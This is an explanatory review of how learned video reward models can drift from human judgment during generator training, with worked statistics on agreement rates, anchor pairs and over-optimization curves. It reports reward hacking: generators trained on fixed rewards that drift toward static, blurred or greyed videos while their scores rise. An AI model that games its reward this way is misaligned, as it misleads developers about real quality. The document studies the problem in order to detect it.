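# Checking learned video rewards against human judgment: study design, statistical power and cost

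## Learned video rewards and the proposal to check them against people

A video reward model is a neural network that takes in a video, usually along with the text prompt or still image used to generate it, and outputs a number meant to predict how people would rate the video. In the later stages of building a video generator, developers adjust the generator until its videos get higher scores from the reward model. They use a reward model because human viewers are too slow and too expensive to rate every video that a training run produces.

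The substitution works only while the scores follow human judgment, and they can stop doing so during training. The generator may learn to earn reward through features that people do not value, which is called reward hacking. Some researchers therefore propose that, at intervals during training, people compare videos from the generator's current version and the developers check whether the reward model ranks those videos the same way. Many more papers recommend such checks than include them.

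### From preferences to a trained generator

A video generator first learns to imitate a very large collection of web video. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers do next and explains why imitation is not enough. Web video is noisy, and a model that reproduces its general statistics may still let a face change over a long clip or miss half of a complicated prompt. Training on a reward is one remedy, and research on it has grown quickly since 2022.

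The process starts with preference pairs. Each pair holds two videos for the same prompt or image and a label marking the better one. The label can come from a person or from a proxy, an automatic measure that the developers trust to rank videos roughly as people would.

The developers then fit a reward model r to the labels. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

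P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives video A a score of 1.2 and video B a score of 0.4, the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(1.2 − 0.4) = σ(0.8), or 69%. If the labeller did pick A, the loss for this pair is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller picked B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the fitting procedure pushes A's score down and B's up. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Researchers can test the prediction by asking people to choose between the videos.

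Next comes the generator. The usual aim is to maximise

E[r(video, prompt)] − β · KL(new generator ‖ starting generator)

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's output has moved from where it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from a limited set of videos, so there is less reason to trust its scores on videos unlike them.

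Developers pursue this aim in several ways. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the generator makes a group of videos for one prompt, and each video's reward is compared with the group's average. With rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the last two videos more likely and the first less likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without an explicit reward model. These preferences do not always come from people. VideoDPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues describe, uses an automatic score to rank several videos per prompt and choose the winners and losers.

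*Seedance 1.0* (2025), the technical report on a ByteDance generator, describes a more direct method, in which the developers maximise the combined output of three reward models. One model covers basics such as prompt match and structural stability, another covers motion, and the third covers aesthetics. Human annotators picked the best and worst videos on each dimension, and these videos included some from different stages of the generator. The developers ran several rounds of learning between the generator and the reward models.

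### VideoReward as a template

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the reward model that much later work copies or reuses. They used 12 text-to-video generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 text prompts, then formed 182,000 triplets, each a prompt with two videos from different generators. Professional annotators recorded which video was better, or whether the two tied, on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (the match between video and prompt). Three people judged each sample independently, and a further reviewer settled disagreements.

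The resulting model, VideoReward, adds score outputs to a small vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. The team found that plain Bradley-Terry, which doesn't allow for ties, often gave tied videos clearly different scores, so they used an extension in which a parameter θ sets how common ties are. At their setting, θ = 5, two videos with equal scores have a two-in-three chance of a tie, and each has a one-in-six chance of winning. VideoReward computes visual and motion quality from the video alone and uses the prompt only for text alignment, because in a network that computes every score after processing the prompt, the same video can get different visual-quality scores under different prompts.

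On a separate benchmark of about 26,500 pairs from recent generators, VideoReward chose the same video as the human annotators in 73.6% of the pairs that were not ties, where guessing would give 50%. It outperformed every other model the team tested, but it still disagreed with people on about a quarter of those pairs, even before anyone had optimised a generator against it. The agreement of VideoScore, an older reward model, fell from 71.7% on short clips from early generators to 50.2% on the recent ones.

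Other projects use VideoReward under its project's other name, VideoAlign. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) takes its rewards for motion and text alignment from VideoAlign-based models that the developers fine-tuned on their own labels. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) uses the original model, frozen, as the reward for every training method it compares. An error in VideoReward can therefore affect other projects' results.

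### VBench++ scores in place of human labels

Liu and colleagues tested their methods only on text-to-video generation. Image-to-video generation also requires the person, object or scene in the reference image to stay recognisably the same while the video moves. VideoReward has no score for this, and human labels for it are scarce, so an automatic proxy is attractive.

*VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a large benchmark suite that includes a score for a video's consistency with a reference image. For an image with a clear subject, the software uses DINO, a pretrained image network, to extract numerical features from the image and from each frame. The score is a weighted average of how similar the frames are to the image and how similar neighbouring frames are to each other. For images that show a scene with no distinct subject, the software uses DreamSim, a measure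 that is highly sensitive to changes in the background.

Huang and colleagues compared these scores with human judgment. Annotators chose between pairs of videos, and the team computed each generator's share of wins twice, once from the human choices and once from the automatic scores. The two sets of shares correlated closely. But such a correlation has one data point per generator, and the first image-to-video evaluation covered seven generators. The correlation supports using the scores to rank generators. It does not measure how often the higher-scoring video is the one a person prefers when both clips come from one generator and start from the same image. That agreement is what matters for training, since a GRPO update, for instance, relies entirely on comparisons between such clips.

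The proxy also has a known flaw. A motionless video can score highly on consistency because all its frames are identical. Huang and colleagues recognized this problem in their measures of stability over time and added dynamic degree, a measure of how much motion videos contain, so that a motionless video would lose points on at least one measure. Of the seven generators in their results, Animate-Anything had the highest subject similarity to the reference image, 98.5%, and the lowest dynamic degree, 2.7%. *Dynamic-I2V* (2025) tested completely motionless videos by copying a single image into 49 frames and running the result through the image-to-video benchmark, leaving out the camera-motion test. These videos reached state-of-the-art scores.

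### ICReward and its call for human validation

In 2025, two students at Stanford University used this proxy to train a reward model, ICReward, for a course project. They had planned to collect human labels of image-to-video consistency but used VBench++ instead because so few such labels existed. They propose periodic human validation at the end of their report.

ICReward follows the VideoReward design but takes patches of the reference image instead of a text prompt. One added token gathers information from both the image patches and the video frames, and a final layer turns it into a single consistency score. The training data were 300 reference images, each with five videos from the generator Open-Sora, plus about 30 poor clips that the students added by hand to cover bad cases. Five videos make ten pairs, so the main set holds at most 3,000 pairs. The students labeled the video with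 the higher VBench++ score in each pair as preferred, without using any human choices, and fitted ICReward to these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.

On held-out pairs, ICReward picked the same video as VBench++ 83% of the time. A simpler baseline, a small network on top of features from the image model CLIP, did so about 75% of the time.

The 83% measures how often ICReward agrees with VBench++, not how often VBench++ is wrong. If, for illustration, VBench++ agreed with people on 75% of these pairs, ICReward could agree with people on anywhere from 58% to 92%, depending on whether it differed from VBench++ on pairs that VBench++ had ranked correctly or incorrectly. With 100% held-out accuracy, it would agree with people on exactly 75%. When VBench++ ranks a nearly frozen clip above a lively one that people prefer, making the same mistake raises ICReward's held-out accuracy.

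The students then trained a scaled-down version of Open-Sora on the reward. The generator made two videos for an image, ICReward scored both, and the update favoured videos like the higher-scoring one. They judged the result by CLIPSim, a similarity of CLIP features, and the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which falls as the statistics of generated videos approach those of real ones. The comparison condition, which they call zero-shot, uses ICReward only to pick the best of five videos from the generator before this training. They write that training lowered FVD by 6.5 points relative to zero-shot, but their table lists 89.67 for zero-shot and 90.1 after training, which is slightly worse. The CLIPSim gain is 0.03 in the text and 0.02 in the table. On these numbers, training the generator added almost nothing beyond selection, and the students credit most of the improvement to the reward model.

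In the students' small human study, twenty raters judged videos for three reference images. The students attribute the study's size to a lack of responses from classmates. In the first comparison, raters favoured ICReward's pick over the baseline's for all three images. ICReward by construction scores its own pick higher, so each vote for that pick means the rater and the reward model agreed. This is the project's only direct evidence that ICReward tracks human judgment, and it rests on three pairs of videos.

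The second comparison, between zero-shot picks and videos from the trained generator, was closer, and raters preferred the zero-shot pick for one of the three images. The students also report that the human win rate rose from 30% to 52% with training, but it is not clear what the videos were compared against. According to the setup description, raters chose among three clips, including the baseline, which would explain why the two figures do not add up to 100%, but the charts show choices between two. The students call the gain statistically significant but report no test, p-value or confidence interval. Elsewhere they concede that the study had "modest statistical power".

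The students warn that a generator may exploit patterns that ICReward happens to score highly, especially on videos outside the range of VBench++. They list "periodic human validation" among the remedies, along with broader training data and adversarial evaluation. They do not specify an interval between checks, a number of judgments or a threshold for action, and they did not test the proposal by collecting a series of human comparisons during training. They separately suggest adding a little human preference data to training. That might improve the generator, but it would not by itself show how far the existing scores had departed from human judgment.

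*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) comes closer to an actual check. Its generator is a language model that writes code for animations, and its reward is the majority vote of three general vision-language models that answer questions about each video. People judged outputs of the 7-billion-parameter version at every training stage. They agreed with the automatic judges on 100% of cases for the base model, 88.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.7% after training on the reward, so the whole drop came before the reward was used in training. One plausible reason is that the base model's failures were easier to judge. In the example the researchers describe, it produced no playable video. The human judging took about 30 hours per model, so the researchers compared every stage only for the smaller model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, they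 report agreement only at the last stage, where it was 86.9%.

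## What reward drift is and how it shows during training

Reward drift is a change over time in how well a reward model's scores track human judgment of the videos the generator currently makes. Researchers also use "drift" for related problems with other causes. If people and the reward model agree less often in March than in January, the generator may have changed or the reward model may be out of date, but people's standards may also have risen.

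### Four problems called drift

The main concern is that training on the reward changes the generator's videos. After enough updates, they may be unlike anything the reward model learned from, so no labels have corrected its scores for them. This can happen even if the reward model stays the same. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, call this distributional escape and blame it for the failure of a video generator they trained. Adding more rewards does not prevent it. In a comparison of image generators in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), training on several preference rewards raised those rewards well above what any other method reached. It also moved the images further from the starting generator's than training on a single reward did, as measured in the features of the image network DINOv2.

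A reward model can also go out of date when nobody trains against it, because new generators make videos with different strengths and faults. VideoScore's drop to near-chance agreement on clips from recent generators, which Liu and colleagues measured, fits this description. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RewardVerse* that, on ten aspects of video quality, the 2024 version of VideoScore had an average correlation of −0.03 with human ratings, against 0.43 for its 2025 successor. Age is only one possible reason, since the two versions also differ in design and training. On pairs that test the match between prompt and video, the newer version did no better than the older, and both were close to chance. A reward model can also go out of date because tastes change. Viewers who once liked any smooth motion may come to want motion that suits the scene, but a model fitted to their old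 votes would still reward smoothness.

Tang and colleagues use the term "scalar drift" for a scoring fault unrelated to training time. They studied general vision-language models prompted to rate videos from 1 to 5 without being told what each number means. Such a model may give nearly all its scores within a narrow band, and its scores or choices may change when someone rewords the instruction or reorders the clips. In their test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated 240 videos at 4.75 on average, 1.1 points above the human average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Given 240 pairs, it assigned different scores to the two videos in just 58. It ranked 93% of those 58 correctly, but breaking the ties at random would bring its accuracy over all the pairs to about 60%. When the team showed it both clips at once and then swapped their order, its choice changed in 79% of 48 pairs. A model choosing at random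 would change its choice half the time, and one that always picked the first clip would change it every time.

Reading the score differently is part of the remedy. Tang and colleagues averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so that a 60% chance of "4" and a 40% chance of "5" counts as 4.4. This separated 239 of the 240 pairs, with 79.5% accuracy. Adding a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights, nearly doubled the spread of the scores but lowered the accuracy to 75.4%. Their finished system, RewardVerse, learns to write a rubric from the prompt before it scores any video. After RewardVerse was trained on 480 preference pairs, the variation in its scores under reworded instructions, relative to their overall spread, fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

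Raters' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when the data were densest, it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

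Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below some minimum. Suppose two answers are worth 5 and 6 to a voter whose minimum is 5.5. The voter picks the second answer. If the minimum later rises to 6.5, the same voter marks both as bad, although the second is still better. This seems to have happened to individual voters, and not only because new people arrived, since the rise was 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month.

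Ratings can also drift upward. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted an automatic evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas and then collected a second wave of ratings. The AI-written ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher, but an unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points, and no gain remained after correcting for that rise. Without the control idea, the researchers would have credited the evaluator with an improvement that came from the raters. Both studies concern text, but a study that asks people to rate videos from 1 to 5 every few weeks has the same weakness, and asking which of two videos is better avoids much of it.

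### Agreement rate and win rate

Two numbers capture most of what a human check can find. The agreement rate is how often the reward model and a person choose the same video from a pair that the current checkpoint made for the same prompt or image. The win rate, as a measure of training, is how often people choose a video from the current checkpoint over one from an earlier checkpoint.

The agreement rate shows whether the next update is likely to make the videos more like what people prefer, since methods such as GRPO learn from differences between clips made by the same checkpoint. The win rate shows whether the updates so far have improved the videos. Either rate can be good while the other is poor.

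Suppose people judge a clip by its sharpness plus its motion, and the reward model measures only sharpness. In the starting generator's clips, the two qualities vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the reward model and a person agree on which clip is better in 75% of pairs. Nearly motionless clips are easier to make sharp, so training on this reward leads the generator to produce still clips. Average sharpness rises by 1 point, and motion falls from an average of 3 points to 0 in every clip. Clips from the new checkpoint differ only in sharpness, so the agreement rate rises to 100%. But when people compare a new clip with one from the starting generator, they choose the new one only 12% of the time.

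No clip from the current checkpoint has any motion, so comparing these clips with each other doesn't test how the reward model judges motion. Comparing them with clips from an earlier checkpoint, which do have motion, tests this. A developer who tracked only agreement would conclude from these numbers that the reward model had improved.

### When the videos in a pair become alike

The agreement rate can also fall when nothing is wrong with the reward model. Suppose a model's scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly predict how often people choose one video over another. If the two videos in each pair are 1.5 points apart, people choose the higher-scoring one σ(1.5), or 82%, of the time. If training then makes the generator's output more uniform, so that the videos are only 0.5 points apart, the expected agreement drops to σ(0.5), or 62%, because the videos are nearly equal.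 If the average video had meanwhile improved by 1 point, people would still prefer a typical new video to a typical old one 73% of the time.

Reward training seems to make videos more alike. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares several rewards for training the same video generator and automatically measures the variety among the generator's videos. The variety score was 58.6 for the untrained generator, 52.4 after training on VideoAlign (also called VideoReward) and 29.5 after training on PickScore, a reward model for images. Simply comparing agreement rates at an early and a late checkpoint would therefore tend to exaggerate the reward model's decline.

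One remedy is to sort the pairs from each checkpoint by reward gap, the difference between the two scores, and compare agreement within bands such as 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and above 1. In the example above, pairs with a gap of 0.5 would show 62% agreement both before and after training, so the apparent decline would disappear. If agreement in that band had dropped to 52%, the same gap would have become a weaker predictor of human judgment.

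Matching works less well when the reward model makes random errors, as every real one does. Suppose the true gaps between videos have a variance of 1, and the errors in the measured gaps have a variance of 0.25. On average, the true gap is then 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the measured gap. If the videos become more alike and the variance of the true gaps falls to 0.25, the true gap averages only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, of the measured gap. At a measured gap of 1 point, expected agreement falls from about 68% to about 62%, even though the reward model's errors have not grown. A small decline after matching therefore doesn't prove that the generator has left the reward model's range. It is still bad for training, because more of each measured difference is noise.

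The other remedy is a fixed anchor set, a group of pairs that developers collect once and include in every round. The difficulty of these pairs cannot change, and a frozen reward model always makes the same choices on them because it gives the same clip the same score every time. Any change in agreement on the anchor pairs, beyond sampling noise, therefore comes from the people judging them. Developers can compare that change with the change on new pairs. The method worked in Chen and colleagues' data, where estimating each month's change in strictness from other models' pairs and subtracting it reduced the average rise in "both are bad" from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

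Anchor pairs contain only old videos, however, so they cannot show that the generator has started producing different kinds of video. To detect this change, developers can keep one older clip for each prompt and pair every new clip with it. These comparisons stay informative even if all the new clips look the same. The same votes give both a win rate, which is how often people prefer the new clip, and an agreement rate, which is how often they prefer the clip the reward model scores higher. The two rates are identical if the reward model scores every new clip above its older counterpart, because its choice is then always the new clip.

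With new pairs, anchor pairs and comparisons against older clips in the same round, the four problems leave different traces:

| What has changed | New pairs | Anchor pairs | New clips against older clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator has left the reward model's range | Agreement usually falls, but can hold or rise | No change | Win rate stalls or falls while the reward rises |
| People's tastes have moved away from the reward model's training labels | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Win rate may go either way |
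| A prompted judge's scale has shifted or collapsed | Many ties, or unstable agreement | Scores change when the wording or order changes | Human win rate stays the same |
| Raters have become stricter | Lower ratings, much the same choices | Lower ratings, much the same choices | Win rate holds roughly steady |

Applying an old reward model to a new kind of generator is hard to distinguish from escape during training, because in both cases agreement on the new pairs is low and the anchor pairs show no change. Measuring agreement before the first update helps separate the two, since the updates cannot have caused agreement that was already low. A developer can detect a prompted judge's instability without human votes by running the judge again with the clips in the opposite order.

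### Over-optimization in language models

The standard account of what happens when a generator leaves its reward model's range comes from work on language models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far one can optimise against a reward model before real quality falls. Human votes at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of these labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and recorded the gold score as they did so.

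They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

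Picking the best of five, as the ICReward students did with videos, gives a KL of 0.81. Picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. With d for the square root of the KL and R for the gain in gold reward, the measurements followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The corresponding KL values are 6.25 and 25. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then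 tested it successfully at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Developers who see only the proxy score cannot tell that the gold score has peaked, which is the basic argument for any outside check.

Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by the proxy gain times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). This shrinkage, which also complicates matching pairs by reward gap, makes the gold gain smaller than the proxy gain, but the gold gain keeps growing. For the gold score to drop, the noise must follow some other distribution, or the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation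 finds.

Gao and colleagues give reasons to doubt that stopping training at a fixed KL, without human checks, would work across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n at a much higher KL. Some changes to a model raise the KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The KL penalty, the term with β in the training objective for generators, did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL. It acted like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

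Their experiments left the role of preference data unclear beyond a general finding that more is better and that proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fill this gap with a law for the best attainable gain:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K), approximately

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL budget, the distance that the generator may move from its start. The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. With plenty of data, moving further brings more gain. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons hold too little information to guide further movement, and moving further risks over-optimization. The budget should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of M. ICReward's main set had at most 3,000 pairs and VideoReward's had 182,000 triplets,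 about 61 times as many. If the law held for video, and leaving constants aside, this would raise the attainable gain by only 23% (√(ln 182,000 / ln 3,000) ≈ 1.23).

Aouad and colleagues derived the law from a simplified model of picking among independent, normally distributed rewards using noisy comparisons. They then tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root specifically. The experiments used only text, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the reward. They left human preferences to later work.

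### Video generators trained on a fixed reward

Su and colleagues provide the closest video counterpart to Gao and colleagues' curves. They trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video generator, on a latent reward model, which scores the generator's compressed and still noisy intermediate output instead of finished frames. This avoids decoding each video, but it also means that nobody sees what the reward model scores. The reward model did reasonably well on the usual test, picking the preferred video in 76.4% of held-out preference pairs.

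Training failed quickly when the reward was the only signal. The score levelled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates, while the decoded videos showed blur by step 15, grid-like patterns by step 24 and complete collapse by step 100.

In a second run, they added a data anchor: the generator kept learning to reproduce real videos alongside the reward training. This run held together for longer, and the damage was harder to spot:

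| Measure | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Spread of generated videos relative to real ones | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The dynamic degrees correspond to 49, 39 and 20 moving videos out of 72, so the number of moving videos fell by more than half while the reward rose. Subject consistency also rose, as it tends to when videos stop moving. Su and colleagues saw such gains in related runs that ended in nearly static video, and call them a symptom of reward hacking. A team that trained for consistency and tracked only a consistency score would have judged this run a success.

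The scores of real videos barely moved, from 0.551 to 0.540, while those of generated videos rose from 0.666 to 0.781, so the reward model was not simply scoring every video higher. By the end, generated videos formed a separate cluster in the reward model's internal features, and nearly all of them scored highly. Their spread, based on distances between neighbouring videos in those features, had shrunk by about a third. That fits the worry about pairs becoming alike, although the measure covers videos for different prompts as well as pairs for the same one.

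The paper's figures for the anchored run are inconsistent. Another of its tables lists a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01 for a fixed reward at step 500, which would mean that motion had hardly changed and image quality had fallen. A plot of the anchored reward shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. Su and colleagues conclude from that plot that a fixed reward leads either to rapid exploitation or to little effective training. The evidence that the anchored run lost motion is therefore weaker than the evidence that the run without the anchor collapsed.

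The speed may also be specific to latent rewards. Su and colleagues point out that small continuous changes in the compressed representation can change the score directly, with no decoder in between. A reward model that scores finished videos may take longer to exploit. Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's latest output.

*Diffusion-DRF* trained a separate copy of the same 1.3-billion-parameter generator on each of several rewards for finished videos. It plotted each copy's overall score during training on VBench-2.0, an automatic benchmark that combines 18 measures of qualities such as creativity, physics and prompt control. Before this training, the generator scored 52.99. With PickScore as the reward, the score dropped early and fell far below that level, and the best checkpoint reached only 49.62. With VideoAlign, the score rose to 53.55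 at step 500 and then declined gradually, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found in text. The visible faults included styles that were not specified in the prompts.

The project's own reward comes from a frozen vision-language model that answers specific questions about each video and explains its answers. The best checkpoint, at step 1,500, scored 55.38, and the researchers acknowledge that training collapses after about 3,000 steps. When the model was asked for longer explanations, the decline came earlier, with the score falling from 54.85 at step 2,000 to 51.89 at step 3,000. The small gain with VideoAlign comes from a single run. Scores from three runs with the project's own reward had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the decline after a peak is better supported than the exact height of the peak.

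Training on a reward can also raise automatic scores for the quality it targets while lowering scores for other qualities. Tang and colleagues trained a larger generator, Wan-2.2-A14B, on VideoReward's visual quality score. Imaging quality rose from 0.640 to 0.648, but a measure of how well the videos matched their prompts fell from 0.428 to 0.392.

All these video results rest on automatic metrics. Su and colleagues used no human raters, and even their preference pairs carried VideoDPO's automatic labels. VBench-2.0's designers calibrated it with human annotations, but nobody asked people to compare the checkpoints along the *Diffusion-DRF* curves. The evidence of failure is still strong in extreme cases, because a grid of artifacts is obvious without a panel of raters. Where the decline is gradual, as with VideoAlign after step 500, it is unknown whether or when viewers would have started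 to prefer the earlier videos.

*Diffusion-DRF* includes a human study of a single checkpoint. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of videos, each with one video from before the generator was trained on the project's own reward and one from after, and judged which followed the prompt better. They chose the trained version in 29% of judgments, the untrained one in 17%, and neither in the rest. Excluding ties, the trained version won 63% of the time, close to the 59.9% that VideoAlign's scores gave it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the automatic preference was not an artifact. But the two win rates do not show how often VideoAlign and the annotators chose the same video. If both had chosen a winner for every pair in the same set, these rates would be compatible with an agreement rate anywhere from 23% to 97%.

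## Whether another automatic measure can do the checking

A developer who worries about reward drift will probably look first for a second automatic measure to run beside the reward. The argument that people must still do some of the checking has four premises:

1. Training a generator on a reward eventually raises the score without improving the videos.
2. Detecting this takes a measure that played no part in the training.
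3. The available automatic measures tend to share the reward model's errors.
4. People notice failures that these measures do not register.

The training runs that collapsed or declined on a fixed reward support the opening premise, but only for rewards that stay fixed.

### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

Su and colleagues attribute their generator's collapse to its videos leaving the reward model's range, so their remedy, CoRe, keeps training the reward model on the generator's current output. CoRe alternates between training the reward model's final layers for ten steps, each with newly generated video, and training the generator for one step. Each stays fixed while the other trains.

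The reward model learns from three kinds of video: a preferred video from the training data (x⁺), a low-quality one from the same data (x⁻) and a generated one (x̂). With ℓ for the reward model's score, the loss is

softplus(ℓ(x̂) − ℓ(x⁺)) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

Each term is the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair, with x⁺ as the winner. If the preferred video scores 1.0, the generated one 0.2 and the low-quality one 0.6, the loss is 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.51, or about 0.63. With only the first term, the reward model could lower the loss by recognising generated video from traces that no viewer would notice. Those traces don't help with the second term, which compares two videos from the data, so the model has to learn something about quality.

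CoRe also restrains the generator. The reward pushes a generated video only until its score matches that of the preferred video for the same prompt. In 44% of generator steps, the score had already reached that level. Another term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the preferred video.

Refitting without these restraints did not prevent the collapse. In one such run, dynamic degree rose to 89.7 by step 300 and then fell to 19.4 by step 750. With the restraints, Su and colleagues report a stable run that averaged 84.05 across six VBench scores at step 600, compared with 81.38 for the untrained generator. But their list of scores for every run has two entries for the full objective at that step, and these average 81.0 and 81.4, which is no gain over the untrained generator.

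This loop uses no human judgment. A generated video counts as worse than the preferred one, whatever it looks like. In the reported run, subject consistency fell from 96.4 to 92.9 as motion increased, and only viewers could judge whether the added motion made up for the lost consistency.

Refitting also makes a human check harder to interpret. Agreement on the fixed anchor pairs may now change because the reward model's choices changed, not only because the raters' judgments did. To tell the two causes apart, developers have to save a copy of the reward model with each checkpoint and rescore the old pairs.

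### Measuring geometry directly

Some kinds of consistency need no model of human preference. If a camera moves around a room, the chair should stay where it was, and software can test whether it did. Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LoGo*, turned this test into a reward for generators that follow camera commands. A pretrained network estimates the depth of each pixel, and the software uses these depths to place pixels from many frames in one 3D space, which it divides into small cubes called voxels. It then projects the combined scene back into each frame and measures the mismatch. The error of a voxel is the average, over its pixels, of

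α · (colour difference)² + (1 − α) · |depth difference|

where α sets the weight on colour. Because every region has its own error, a warped door loses reward even if the rest of the scene is sound.

Training on this local reward improved geometric consistency but made the videos blurrier and greyer, so even a direct physical measurement can fail as a training target. Ma and colleagues attribute the blur and greyness to reward hacking, because smoother edges lower the depth error and duller colours lower the colour error. For example, if two mismatched pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the squared difference is 0.64. Halving the contrast, to 0.7 and 0.3, cuts it to 0.16 without moving anything in the scene.

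The same experiment shows that a measure from outside the training can miss the damage. The score from HPSv3, an image reward model trained on human preferences, fell from 5.09 to 4.47, but VideoReward's visual quality score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. A developer who had used VideoReward as the outside check would have concluded that the videos looked better.

Changing the depth network did not help either. Ma and colleagues repeated the consistency measurement with a different network, Depth Anything 3. The version trained only on the local reward scored 18.2 (higher is better), the same as their final version, which had kept its visual quality as measured by HPSv3. Using a second network guards against errors specific to the first, but it still measures the same property.

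To restore the lost quality, the team blended the local error with an average over the whole video and alternated this reward with others, including HPSv3 itself. The final HPSv3 score was 5.18, above the starting level, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it would have been if the generator had not trained on HPSv3.

Geometry is still worth monitoring where it applies. LoGo covers only static scenes, because a person walking through the room would count as an error. Visual style also affects how well geometry works as a check. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human annotators on 760 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same image and camera commands. Two geometry estimators agreed with people about which video followed the commands better, or whether the two tied, on 71% and 69% of pairs. On artistic images such as oil paintings,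 agreement fell to 39% and 44%.

### Pairs with a known answer

It is hard to tell from ordinary preference pairs whether automatic measures share errors, because the two videos differ in many ways at once. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs that isolate the difference. They took a generated video and made a second version that was worse in a chosen respect, so the right answer was known in advance. They call this a controlled intervention. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight interventions.

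The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the anchor. Guessing would give 50%, and ties count as errors. The reward-model column shows the best of nine models for each row, and the best model is not always the same one.

| How the second version differs | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments in shuffled order | 60.8 | 58.9 | 100 |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | 71.6 | 64.7 | 93 |
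| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7 | 57.5 | 100 |
| One attribute of the prompt changed or removed | 78.9 | 71.4 | 98 |
| 8 generation steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 84 |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3 | 69.6 | 98 |
| Weaker generator (5 billion parameters) | 89.6 | 85.5 | 98 |
| Weakest generator (1.3 billion parameters) | 81.6 | 76.0 | 100 |

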